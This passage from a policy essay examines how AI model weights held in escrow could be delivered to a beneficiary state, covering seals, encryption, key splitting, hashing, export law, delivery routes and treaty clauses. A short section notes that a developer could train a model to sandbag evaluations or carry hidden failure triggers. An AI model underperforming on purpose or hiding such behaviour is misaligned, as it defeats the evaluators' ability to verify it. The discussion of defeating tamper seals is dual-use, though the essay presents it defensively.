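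These results probably overstate what an ordinary customs officer could do, because the testers knew which seal they faced, had practiced on it, and had no courier watching them. But an intelligence service that sees the same embassy's bags every week has much the same advantages once it gets a bag away from the courier. At the average speed, opening and resealing the bag would add 4.3 minutes to the time needed to copy the drive, so half an hour would still be enough.

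The tests are also about 20 years old or more, and seals have improved since. Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials*, describes a container from Sandia National Laboratories whose colored beads turn black permanently on contact with oxygen, so an opening would be hard to hide. However, materials like this can darken with age, and an embassy that found black beads would have to decide whether to accuse its host of opening the bag.

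Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, expected that people would always be able to defeat any seal, but denied that this makes seals useless. How well a seal works depends on how its users buy, store, attach and inspect it, and cheap changes to these routines often help a great deal. Defeating a seal mostly means fooling the person who inspects it, so an embassy could have the seal examined on arrival by someone who knows exactly what it should look like, rather than by whoever is at the loading dock.

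Johnston's team also built "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information showing that nobody has opened the container and erase it on opening. An ordinary seal has to keep the evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to hide that evidence. In one prototype, whose parts cost under $8, the secret information was a code that changed over time in a way outsiders could not predict. A custodian could separately give the beneficiary the means to check the code, so that an intruder who reached the drive would not find what they needed to forge it.

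### Bags that Britain opened in secret

During the Second World War, British intelligence opened neutral countries' diplomatic bags, then resealed them and sent them on. The material it obtained this way was code-named TRIPLEX, which is also the title of a 2009 collection of documents edited by the espionage writer Nigel West and the retired KGB officer Oleg Tsarev.

According to Frontline's *Espionage tales* (2010), a review of the book, the operation depended on delaying couriers. A courier's flight out of Britain would run into mechanical trouble or bad weather, and the airport police would look after the pouch overnight while someone working for the British kept the courier entertained. Technicians photographed the contents and craftsmen replaced the seals. The operation ran throughout the war without incident.

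It did leak, though not to the embassies. Anthony Blunt, the senior officer supervising it for MI5, Britain's security service, was a Soviet agent and passed copies to Moscow, where they remain in the KGB's archives. MI5 acknowledges in its own history that Soviet intelligence penetrated the service through Blunt. The Soviet Union therefore obtained the same papers that Britain had taken from the neutral governments. Stolen AI weights could spread in the same way, because the thief's copy can also be leaked or stolen.

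The operation shows that a competent service could secretly open pouches for years, though one case does not show how common the practice is. Historians know the details largely because a spy betrayed the operation. Photographing papers page by page was also slower than copying a drive. The couriers erred by leaving the pouch with the police, so a courier carrying weights should plan to stay with the bag if delayed overnight.

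### Encrypting the drive

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The usual choice for stored data is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble. In its strongest version, AES-256, the key is a random number 256 bits long. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need

$$\frac{2^{256}}{10^{18} \text{ per second}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{59} \text{ seconds}$$

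to try them all, or more than $10^{51}$ years.

The key is only 32 bytes, so the custodian can send it separately from the terabyte of weights it protects. The safest order is to send the drive first and release the key only after the beneficiary confirms that the drive has arrived. If the drive disappears on the way, the custodian destroys that key, encrypts a fresh copy of the weights with a new one and sends another drive.

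Encryption makes the seal less important, but a broken seal is still evidence that someone may have tried to access the drive. The beneficiary then has good reason to withhold the decryption key and check how well it has been guarded.

Sending the encrypted drive and its key separately helps only if different people carry them. If the same embassy official carries the drive on Monday and the key on Friday, one corrupt official is enough to lose both. Somebody also has to hold the key until release, and that person could lose it, sell it or refuse to hand it over.

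### Dividing the key among five holders

The custodian can reduce this risk by splitting the key into five shares, any three of which restore it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. The key is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the curve.

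Real keys are enormous, but the method works the same way with small numbers. Let the key be 7. The custodian picks two more numbers at random, say 4 and 5, and uses them to build the curve

$$f(x) = 7 + 4x + 5x^2.$$

All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, a prime number that everyone knows. (A real system would use a prime larger than any possible key.)

| Holder | Value of the curve | Share (remainder after dividing by 23) |
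|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 35 | 12 |
| 3 | 64 | 18 |
| 4 | 103 | 11 |
| 5 | 152 | 14 |

If holders 1, 2 and 3 come together, they combine their shares with multipliers that depend only on which holders are present:

$$3 \times 16 - 3 \times 12 + 1 \times 18 = 30,$$

which leaves a remainder of 7, the key. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get the same answer:

$$6 \times 12 - 8 \times 18 + 3 \times 11 = -39,$$

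and adding 46, which is twice 23, gives 7 again.

Suppose a thief steals the shares of holders 1 and 2. The first sum becomes 12 plus the missing third share. That share could be anything from 0 to 22, and each value leads to a different key, so all 23 possible keys remain equally likely, no matter how much computing power the thief has.

If each holder independently has a one-in-ten chance of losing a share, at least three of five shares survive about 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a key that one person holds. If each share instead has an independent one-in-ten chance of being stolen, a thief gets at least three only about 0.9% of the time.

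These figures depend on the holders being independent. Three ministries of the same government are in effect one holder, and three close allies may not be much better. Any three holders can also conspire to restore the key early, or block the release by staying away, since the remaining two shares are not enough. A higher threshold makes early release harder and blocking easier, so the states have to decide which risk worries them more.

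A holder can also cheat by giving a false share. If holder 3 gives 19 instead of 18, the calculation gives 8 and the drive does not open. The others can try again without holder 3 if enough honest holders are present.

Dividing the key does not protect it before the custodian makes the shares or after the beneficiary combines them, because each then knows the whole key. The custodian should delete its copy once the holders have their shares, although nobody can prove that no copy remains. If the custodian also deletes the unencrypted weights, its own staff can't run or leak the model without help from three holders.

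### Checking that the right file arrived

The recipient also needs to know that nobody has altered or replaced the file. A hash, a short number that a computer calculates from the file, serves as a fingerprint for checking this. With SHA-256, a common standard, the hash is 64 characters long however large the file is. Changing one of a model's trillion parameters gives a completely different hash. Finding another file with the same hash should take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

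The states could print the hash of the weights in an annex to their agreement when the custodian receives them. After delivery, the beneficiary hashes its own file and compares the two results, which takes well under an hour for a terabyte. A second hash, of the encrypted file, would let the beneficiary check the drive before asking for the key. The hashes should also cover the software that runs the model, since an attacker could alter that instead of the weights.

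A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A signature helps when the developer replaces the model with a newer version and the printed hash is out of date. But the signature on the old version stays valid, so a dishonest courier could deliver the old model and it would still pass the check. The signed statement should therefore include the version and date, and the beneficiary should know which version to expect.

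A matching hash proves only that the file is the one someone recorded earlier. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the model is any good. If its developer had trained it to fail in certain circumstances, or to favor the developer's own government, the hash would still match.

The states could have experts test the model when it enters the vault and record the hash of the version they tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar check that the evaluated weights are the same as those in use. They also warn that the science of evaluation is young and that many important properties may be impossible to verify. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, note that a developer can train a model to underperform on tests. A good test result is therefore weaker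 evidence of a model's properties than a matching hash is that its file is unchanged.

### How the ciphers stand in late 2026

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, so a custodian needs to keep reviewing its choice of cipher. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a version of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The improved attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one but still needs an impractical amount of data. AES-256, which has 14 rounds and a longer key, leaves a much wider safety margin.

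The same model completely broke HAWK-256, a small test version of a proposed signature method, in under four hours on one server. Nobody was using it to protect anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for such a capability to appear, because the world is still choosing its new standards, unless AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems at once.

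Quantum computers are a bigger threat to public-key encryption, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a network without meeting first. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve methods, which have been used for this purpose for decades. The U.S. standards institute NIST has therefore issued post-quantum replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

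On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the work of an internal Claude model. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even at the lowest security levels, vastly more than guessing a 256-bit key would take. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack but could not tell whether it would ever become practical.

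On December 2, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies did not name the methods, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

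The companies' plans suggest that they take this seriously. They had expected to spend several years moving their systems to post-quantum methods, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an American executive order from June had given federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

A custodian can avoid most of this uncertainty by encrypting the drive with AES-256 and having people carry the key shares by hand, because secrecy then doesn't depend on public-key methods. If the custodian has to send the key over a network, it could follow the panel's advice to use the highest security level available and to combine methods built on different mathematics. ML-KEM is usually combined with an older algorithm, which might be one of those with an undisclosed weakness. A second post-quantum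 method from another family would be a better choice.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than trusting any one algorithm. This is good advice for the copy in the vault, which the custodian can re-encrypt with a stronger one.

### Copying now, decrypting later

The custodian cannot re-encrypt a copy that someone else has already made. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Storing a terabyte is cheap, so an intelligence service that intercepts an encrypted model has little reason to delete it.

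This matters less for AI weights than for many state secrets. An informant's name can still get someone killed after 20 years, whereas a model that was the best in the world in 2026 will probably be unremarkable long before then. There are two exceptions. If the beneficiary still relies on the old model, an adversary could study its own copy to find inputs that make the model fail. The weights might also reveal training methods or private data that stay valuable for longer.

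The break could also come much sooner. Anthropic says the newly found weaknesses had always existed. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to report the ones they found, but a government that found one could keep quiet and read the encrypted files it had stored. So the custodian should still try to stop people from copying the encrypted drive.

Old key shares carry a similar risk. If three holders keep their shares, someone could use them to open a stolen copy ten years later, without any advance in codebreaking. Once the beneficiary has confirmed that the delivered model works, the holders should destroy every share they no longer need.

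### After the weights arrive

Encryption in transit stops protecting the weights when the beneficiary starts using them. Ordinary AI chips can only calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the beneficiary has to decrypt the file to run the model. Anyone with enough access to the beneficiary's computers, including its own technicians, can then copy the weights. A thief who failed at the airport has months or years to try again at the data center, where the staff may never have guarded anything so valuable.

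Protected hardware can narrow this gap. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the system that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia already offers this on AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that the chips then available were secure enough against a well-resourced state, the kind of thief a beneficiary would fear.

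Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger design, in which each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. The custodian could encrypt the weights so that only particular chips in the beneficiary's data center could decrypt them. Someone who stole the drive and copied all the center's disks would still have nothing usable. If someone tried to force open an enclosure, it would wipe the keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip.

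Developers would still have to build the proposed hardware, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions might have to compromise on security. The states would also have to trust whoever made the chips. To address this, the proposal includes an open design that anyone can inspect and a monitored supply chain, but checking that a finished chip matches its published design is itself hard.

It would also change what the beneficiary receives. If the weights can never leave the enclosure, the beneficiary can use the model privately but may not be able to modify it or move it to other machines. A state that had been promised the weights might reasonably complain that it had received only the use of them.

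Control over the chips matters even more. The proposal allows anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states to set the chip's rules, and the chips could stop working unless they received a software update every few months. Whoever supplied the updates could then switch off a delivered model by withholding them. The beneficiary should insist on rules that nobody can change without its consent, and on chips that keep working without updates. It also needs a way to recover if a fire destroys the chips, such as an encrypted backup that the custodian can prepare for replacement chips.

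## Ways to deliver released weights, compared

Strong encryption can make a stolen drive useless for years, but someone still has to choose a route for the drive and the key. Published work on sharing AI models discusses at length who should receive weights and on what conditions, but very little of it covers how to transport them.

### Proposals for sharing weights and for keeping them in place

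Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider escrow for a different purpose, as one way the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States would deposit money, assets or computing capacity with a third party, and would forfeit the deposit if it broke its promise.

They call the idea speculative and describe three difficulties. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. The size of the deposit is hard to set, because a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. And a country with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, which would at least force the attacker to strike the holder and its rival at the same time.

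Weights in escrow differ from money in escrow. A government or company that deposits a model keeps its own copy, so it gives nothing up and has nothing to recover by force. It risks the holder giving the model to someone else. The danger in timing is also that the weights are released too late rather than too early. The deposit loses value unless somebody keeps replacing it with newer models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closer to describing how weights would be delivered. Belfield imagines a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies that trains one leading model. Members could use it remotely, or the partnership could securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant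 that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. An international agency would oversee the transfer of weights and monitor the recipients for unauthorized copying and dangerous modifications. Belfield says the transfer would be secure but does not specify how the weights would travel.

Other proposals take the opposite approach. Scher and Thiergart favor strong security to keep weights inside a data center, because nobody can monitor every use of a model without knowing where all the copies are. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of data centers and AI chips. They warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

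The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would confine the chips instead. It would ban concentrations of computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 hold 1,280 gigabytes, and a beneficiary could just about run a one-terabyte model without being monitored. Larger models would need more chips than the limit allows. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 35 H100s at one byte per parameter.

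The most practical guidance on moving weights is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states. Under it, weights stay in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with hardware that limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media with suitable safeguards. But the standard covers movement between one organization's own sites, without customs inspection.

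### Export law on weights

The United States no longer has a general export control on AI weights. It created one in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave certain weights their own classification, 4E091. That May, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, it formally removed most of the rule, including the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The notice in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced the rule.

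This gives an American custodian little reassurance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning. By July 1 the department was lifting the controls, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

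So weights that are not on the control list can come to need a license within days. The June order concerned access to models, and a government willing to cut off that access would presumably be at least as willing to block delivery of the weights themselves.

The November rule also restricts the chips a beneficiary would need. It adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. A government in one of those countries could lawfully receive a model and then have to wait for permission to import the chips. The rule's 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already in transit is worth borrowing. A similar provision could have helped Finland's customs officers when they stopped the Russian paintings.

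Other possible hosts also have broad powers to restrict exports. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation counts electronic transmission as an export and lets a member state require a license for an unlisted item on grounds of public security. China's 2020 export control law covers technical data, and that year the government also added some AI methods, such as personalized recommendation, to its catalogue of restricted technologies. A custodian in any of these places should get a written license before the weights arrive, whether or not they are on the control list at the time.

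### Drives that have already crossed borders

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives full of training data. They planned to build a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips and bring it back to China. They split the drives among four suitcases to avoid attention at Malaysian customs, instead of using one suitcase as they had the year before.

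The drives carried data out, and the model's weights would have come back in someone's luggage. The method worked because no official was looking for the drives. A host state that had just watched a custodian release a model would know what to look for and roughly when. The Estonian diplomats who carried state records to their embassies had a better method, if they used diplomatic bags.

### One delivery, five routes

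The comparison below is original analysis that applies the law, incidents and tests to one invented case. Nobody appears to have tried any of the routes with a model held in trust.

A dozen governments have set up the custodian by treaty, as an international organization. It keeps a one-terabyte model in a vault in the host state, encrypted with AES-256. Five governments, none of them the host or the beneficiary, each hold a share of the key, and any three shares restore it. The beneficiary has an embassy in the host state, but there is no direct flight between the two countries, so travelers change planes in a transit state. That state is a party to the VCDR but has joined no convention on the privileges of international organizations.

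Then the agreed emergency happens and the custodian must release the model. The host has begun to regret the arrangement.

### Route 1: the embassy's bag

Embassy staff arrive at the vault with seals, labels and a courier's papers. They compute the hash of the encrypted file, compare it with the one in the agreement, sign for the drive and close the bag there.

Until the embassy signs, the drive is the custodian's property and its safety depends on the host agreement. After that, it has the best legal protection a traveling drive can get, because the VCDR protects the diplomatic bag in both the host state and the transit state. The embassy's claim that the drive is for official use is good but open to argument, so the agreement should settle the question.

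The host cannot lawfully seize the bag, but it can delay it in many ways, for example over an expired airport pass or a broken scanner. The transit state can leave the courier's visa application unanswered. A thief who opens the bag gets an encrypted file without the key. When the drive reaches the capital, the ministry recomputes the hash, and the holders send their shares of the key only after the ministry reports a match.

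This route depends on a working embassy, which may have closed in a crisis serious enough to trigger a release. Article 45 of the VCDR partly addresses this problem. If two states break off relations, the host must still respect and protect the mission's premises, property and archives, and the beneficiary may entrust its interests to a third state that the host accepts. That state's embassy could collect the drive, send it to its capital in its own diplomatic bag and hand it over there. Since the host has to accept the third state, the parties should name two or three candidates in the agreement, while they are still on good terms.

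### Route 2: the custodian's bag

The host agreement can give the custodian a bag with the same protection as a diplomatic one, as Kazakhstan's did for the IAEA. The custodian's own staff carry the drive in it to the beneficiary's ministry and leave with a signed receipt. This is better proof of delivery than the embassy's bag provides, because the custodian no longer sees that bag once it leaves the vault.

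When the plane lands in the transit state, customs officers can treat the bag as ordinary luggage and keep it while they investigate. Hungary kept Oschadbank's cash for 62 days. The file would still be encrypted, and the hash would reveal any change to it, but the beneficiary would have to wait for its model.

The main reason to use this kind of bag is that it works for a beneficiary with no embassy in the host state. Its weakness is that it loses its legal status as a bag at the first foreign airport. The custodian can remove that weakness, and a one-page written promise from the transit state is enough.

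If the transit state refuses, a friendly member government with embassies in both the host state and the beneficiary's capital could send the drive from one to the other in its own diplomatic bag, which the transit state would have to leave closed. The member would need to explain why someone else's AI model was an article for its own official use. Its best answer is probably that it is carrying out its duties under the treaty that set up the custodian.

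### Route 3: the network

A network transfer is the fastest way to move the weights themselves. At 10 gigabits a second, sending even a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 37 minutes, so a host that needs a cabinet meeting to decide whether to interfere will probably decide too late.

If the file goes through the embassy, only the transfer from the embassy to the ministry is clearly protected as official correspondence. The host state or a network operator along the path can slow or cut the connection, although traffic can often go around an operator. The ministry can confirm delivery within the hour by hashing the file.

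An eavesdropper gets a complete encrypted copy of the weights, possibly without anyone ever finding out. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several encryption devices in a row can adequately secure a long-distance link against a capable state. Their draft allows no direct network connections between enclaves.

That is a strong objection, but it covers two dangers. An attacker might use the link to get into the vault's computers, or might record what passes through it. The custodian can largely avoid the first danger by encrypting the file on a machine that never goes online and copying the result to a separate machine for sending. An intruder who broke into the sending machine would find only the encrypted file. Nothing prevents the recording, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the cipher and the key shares. I would use this route only in a week when planes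 are not flying.

### Route 4: send the copy early and the key late

The beneficiary could receive an encrypted copy of the weights years before it needs one. A drive would travel to its capital in the embassy's diplomatic bag while relations are good, and stay in a safe there. In an emergency, only the decryption key would still have to be sent.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nearest published idea, "model locking". Chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody can use the weights outside an approved environment until an oversight body grants a key. Model locking is meant to slow the release of models, but the same lock can guarantee a release if the key holders are committed to opening it.

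The key has strong legal protection in transit. Each holder is a government, which can send its share in code to its own embassy in the beneficiary's capital, where the ambassador hands it over on paper. Article 27 was written to protect messages like this. A share for a 256-bit key is about 64 characters long, so a slow connection is enough. Neither the host state nor the airport in the transit state plays any part in the release. Only the holders can block it, and at least three of the five would have to refuse.

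The beneficiary can hash its drive every year to check that the file has not changed, but it cannot confirm that the encrypted file contains the weights. A dishonest custodian could have encrypted random numbers instead. One remedy is for the custodian to prepare ten drives, each encrypted with a different key. The beneficiary's inspectors choose one at random to take home, then watch the custodian decrypt the other nine inside the vault and check each result against the agreed hash. A custodian that had faked one drive would escape detection only if the inspectors chose that drive, a chance of one in ten. If it had faked two or more, the inspectors would always find at least one.

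The beneficiary might try to open the model early, since it would have the encrypted file in its own safe for years and more reason than anyone to decrypt it. It could bribe three holders or find a flaw in the cipher. If the vault kept the file instead, the beneficiary would also have to steal it. The states could encrypt the file a second time and let the custodian keep the second key, but the host would once more be able to block the release.

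Choosing the holders carefully is a better protection. The states can also cancel this kind of delivery at any time before release. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, every encrypted copy in every capital becomes useless, though the states would have to trust that no holder had kept a spare. Someone also has to deliver a new drive for each new model, which is inconvenient but serves as a rehearsal.

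### Route 5: leave the weights where they are

The last option is to run the model in the host state, on premises that nobody may enter without the beneficiary's consent. The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg already contains most of the wording this arrangement would need. The beneficiary's officials send questions to the model from home and receive its answers, without the weights leaving the host state.

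This keeps the vault's best defense in place. Suppose the beneficiary's officials receive 50 million words of answers a day. At six bytes a word, that is 300 megabytes a day, and a terabyte would take more than nine years to leave the building at that rate. A hardware limit on outgoing data could stop a thief from sending out the weights without slowing the officials' work.

The officials also need to know that they are using the right model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a remote user can check that a hardware enclave, the protected part of a chip used in confidential computing, is genuine and runs the expected code before sending it anything. The parties could also record answers to a set of test questions and repeat the questions at unpredictable times.

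However, the chip that decrypts the model stands on the territory of the state that the beneficiary distrusts. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips do not design the chips' protections to withstand physical attack. The beneficiary's guards would have to keep people away from the machines. If they failed, a thief could get a working model, whereas a thief on any of the other routes would normally get only an encrypted one.

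Since November 2026, American export rules have required a license to supply the advanced chips they cover to any data center, in any country, that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo. The rule refers to companies, so a foreign ministry may fall outside it, but a national AI company would not.

A beneficiary could also object that it has received nothing. The host can cut the power or the cable on any day, but has only one chance to stop a drive in transit. Patell and Guest treat this power as an advantage. They suggest that the United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. With released weights, the host would have the same leverage over the beneficiary, and it should not.

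*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that restrictions on access can deepen poorer countries' dependence on infrastructure concentrated elsewhere. Its suggested limits on control through hardware would help here. Several parties would have to agree before anyone restricted the chips, a log would record each decision, and the power to restrict would lapse unless the parties renewed it. A second site in another country would help more. Even so, remote use is better suited to a beneficiary that needs the model in ordinary times than to one insuring itself against a break with the host.

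### The routes side by side

| Route | Legal cover | Who can block it | What a thief gets | How the beneficiary confirms delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embassy's bag | Diplomatic bag in both states, from the vault door onward | Host, by delay or by breaking the VCDR; transit state, by withholding a visa | Encrypted file | Hash on arrival, before the key moves |
| 2. Custodian's bag | Host agreement; no treaty cover in the transit state | Transit state, lawfully | Encrypted file, and weeks alone with the drive | Handover by the custodian's staff, then hash |
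| 3. Network | Doubtful as far as the embassy; official correspondence after that | Host or network operators, by slowing or cutting the connection | Encrypted file, with no sign of theft | Hash within the hour |
| 4. Early copy, late key | Diplomatic bag for the drive; coded messages to embassies for the key shares | Any three of the five key holders | Encrypted file; the model itself if three shares also leak | Spot checks at the vault, yearly hash, final hash after decryption |
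| 5. Run in the host state | Special agreement for the premises; less certain for messages in transit | Host, on any day | The working model, if guards and hardware both fail | Remote check of the enclave, test questions |

Sending the copy early works best against a hostile host, because the copy makes its risky journey while everyone still wants it to arrive. But this method is weak against a dishonest beneficiary, so states that fear the beneficiary more than the host should keep the file in the vault and rely on the embassy's bag.

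The routes also combine well. A beneficiary with an early copy in its safe loses little if the host later blocks a newer version at the airport, because it can run the old version while it disputes the block.

### Should the weights move at all?

Four of the five routes end with a copy that nobody can recall. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor how people use it, limit the rate of use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

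The paper argues against publishing the most capable models. Delivering a model to one government is much less drastic, because the recipient is known, can be located and has treaty obligations. But the sender loses control of that copy just as completely, and monitors like Belfield's could not count copies kept elsewhere.

But the beneficiary wants protection from exactly this power to recall a model. Anthropic's foreign users learned in June 2026 that a government could make a company turn off a model within days. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to such models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw, regardless of alliances. A copy that the depositor could still switch off would give the beneficiary little more than an ordinary subscription does.

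I think the answer depends on the model. If a single leaked copy could help someone cause mass deaths, the objection is decisive and the states should promise only access. The objection is much weaker for a model that public ones will match within a year, because by about the time a copy might leak, it would be no more dangerous than they are.

The difficult cases lie in between, and public models may lag in exactly the abilities that matter. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. Still, public models had been narrowing the gap.

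Locking the weights to particular chips would be a compromise if the beneficiary keeps control of the chips' rules. In any case, the states should decide before they put a model in the vault. If they wait until the emergency, the host will raise the question and have a respectable argument for refusing to release the drive.

### Clauses for a delivery agreement

No existing treaty covers the delivery of weights, so the parties would have to write one. The clauses below are original, but they draw on the IAEA's agreements with Kazakhstan and China, Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, and the failures at various airports.

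1. A device that holds released weights, their software or their keys is an article for the official use of the beneficiary state. Once its mission has custody, the data are part of the mission's archives, at any time and wherever they may be.
2. The host state licenses the export of the weights to the beneficiary state from the day they enter the vault. No later law or order of the host state restricts that export.
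3. The device belongs to the custodian until a representative named in the annex signs for it in the vault. It then belongs to the beneficiary state.
4. The courier may stay with the device at all times, up to the door of the aircraft. Any scan takes place in the courier's sight and ends within five minutes. The presence of a storage device is no reason to delay or return the bag.
5. An authority that detains a device in breach of this agreement keeps it sealed, connects it to no equipment and returns it within 48 hours.
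6. Each key holder delivers its share within 24 hours of the release decision, through its own mission in the beneficiary state's capital where it has one.
7. Delivery is complete when the beneficiary state confirms that the hash of the decrypted file matches the annex. Until then the custodian sends further copies on request, by any of the listed routes.
8. The tribunal named in the annex may order the sealing or return of a device within three days of a request, and the parties comply at once.
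9. Once a year the parties deliver a device full of random numbers by every listed route.

The transit state would sign a separate letter agreeing to treat a package with the custodian's marks and seals as a diplomatic bag, and to decide on a courier's visa within a day. It could withdraw with a year's notice, but a package already on its way would stay protected. The government would be committing to much less than if it joined a convention on international organizations, because the letter covers one custodian and perhaps one package a year.

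The second clause would be the hardest to negotiate. Few governments would give up the right to stop an export they considered dangerous, so a host would probably ask for a national security exception. If it got one, it could block any delivery it disliked. Under a better bargain, the host could examine the test results and refuse a particular model before it entered the vault, but would give up the right to refuse it after that.
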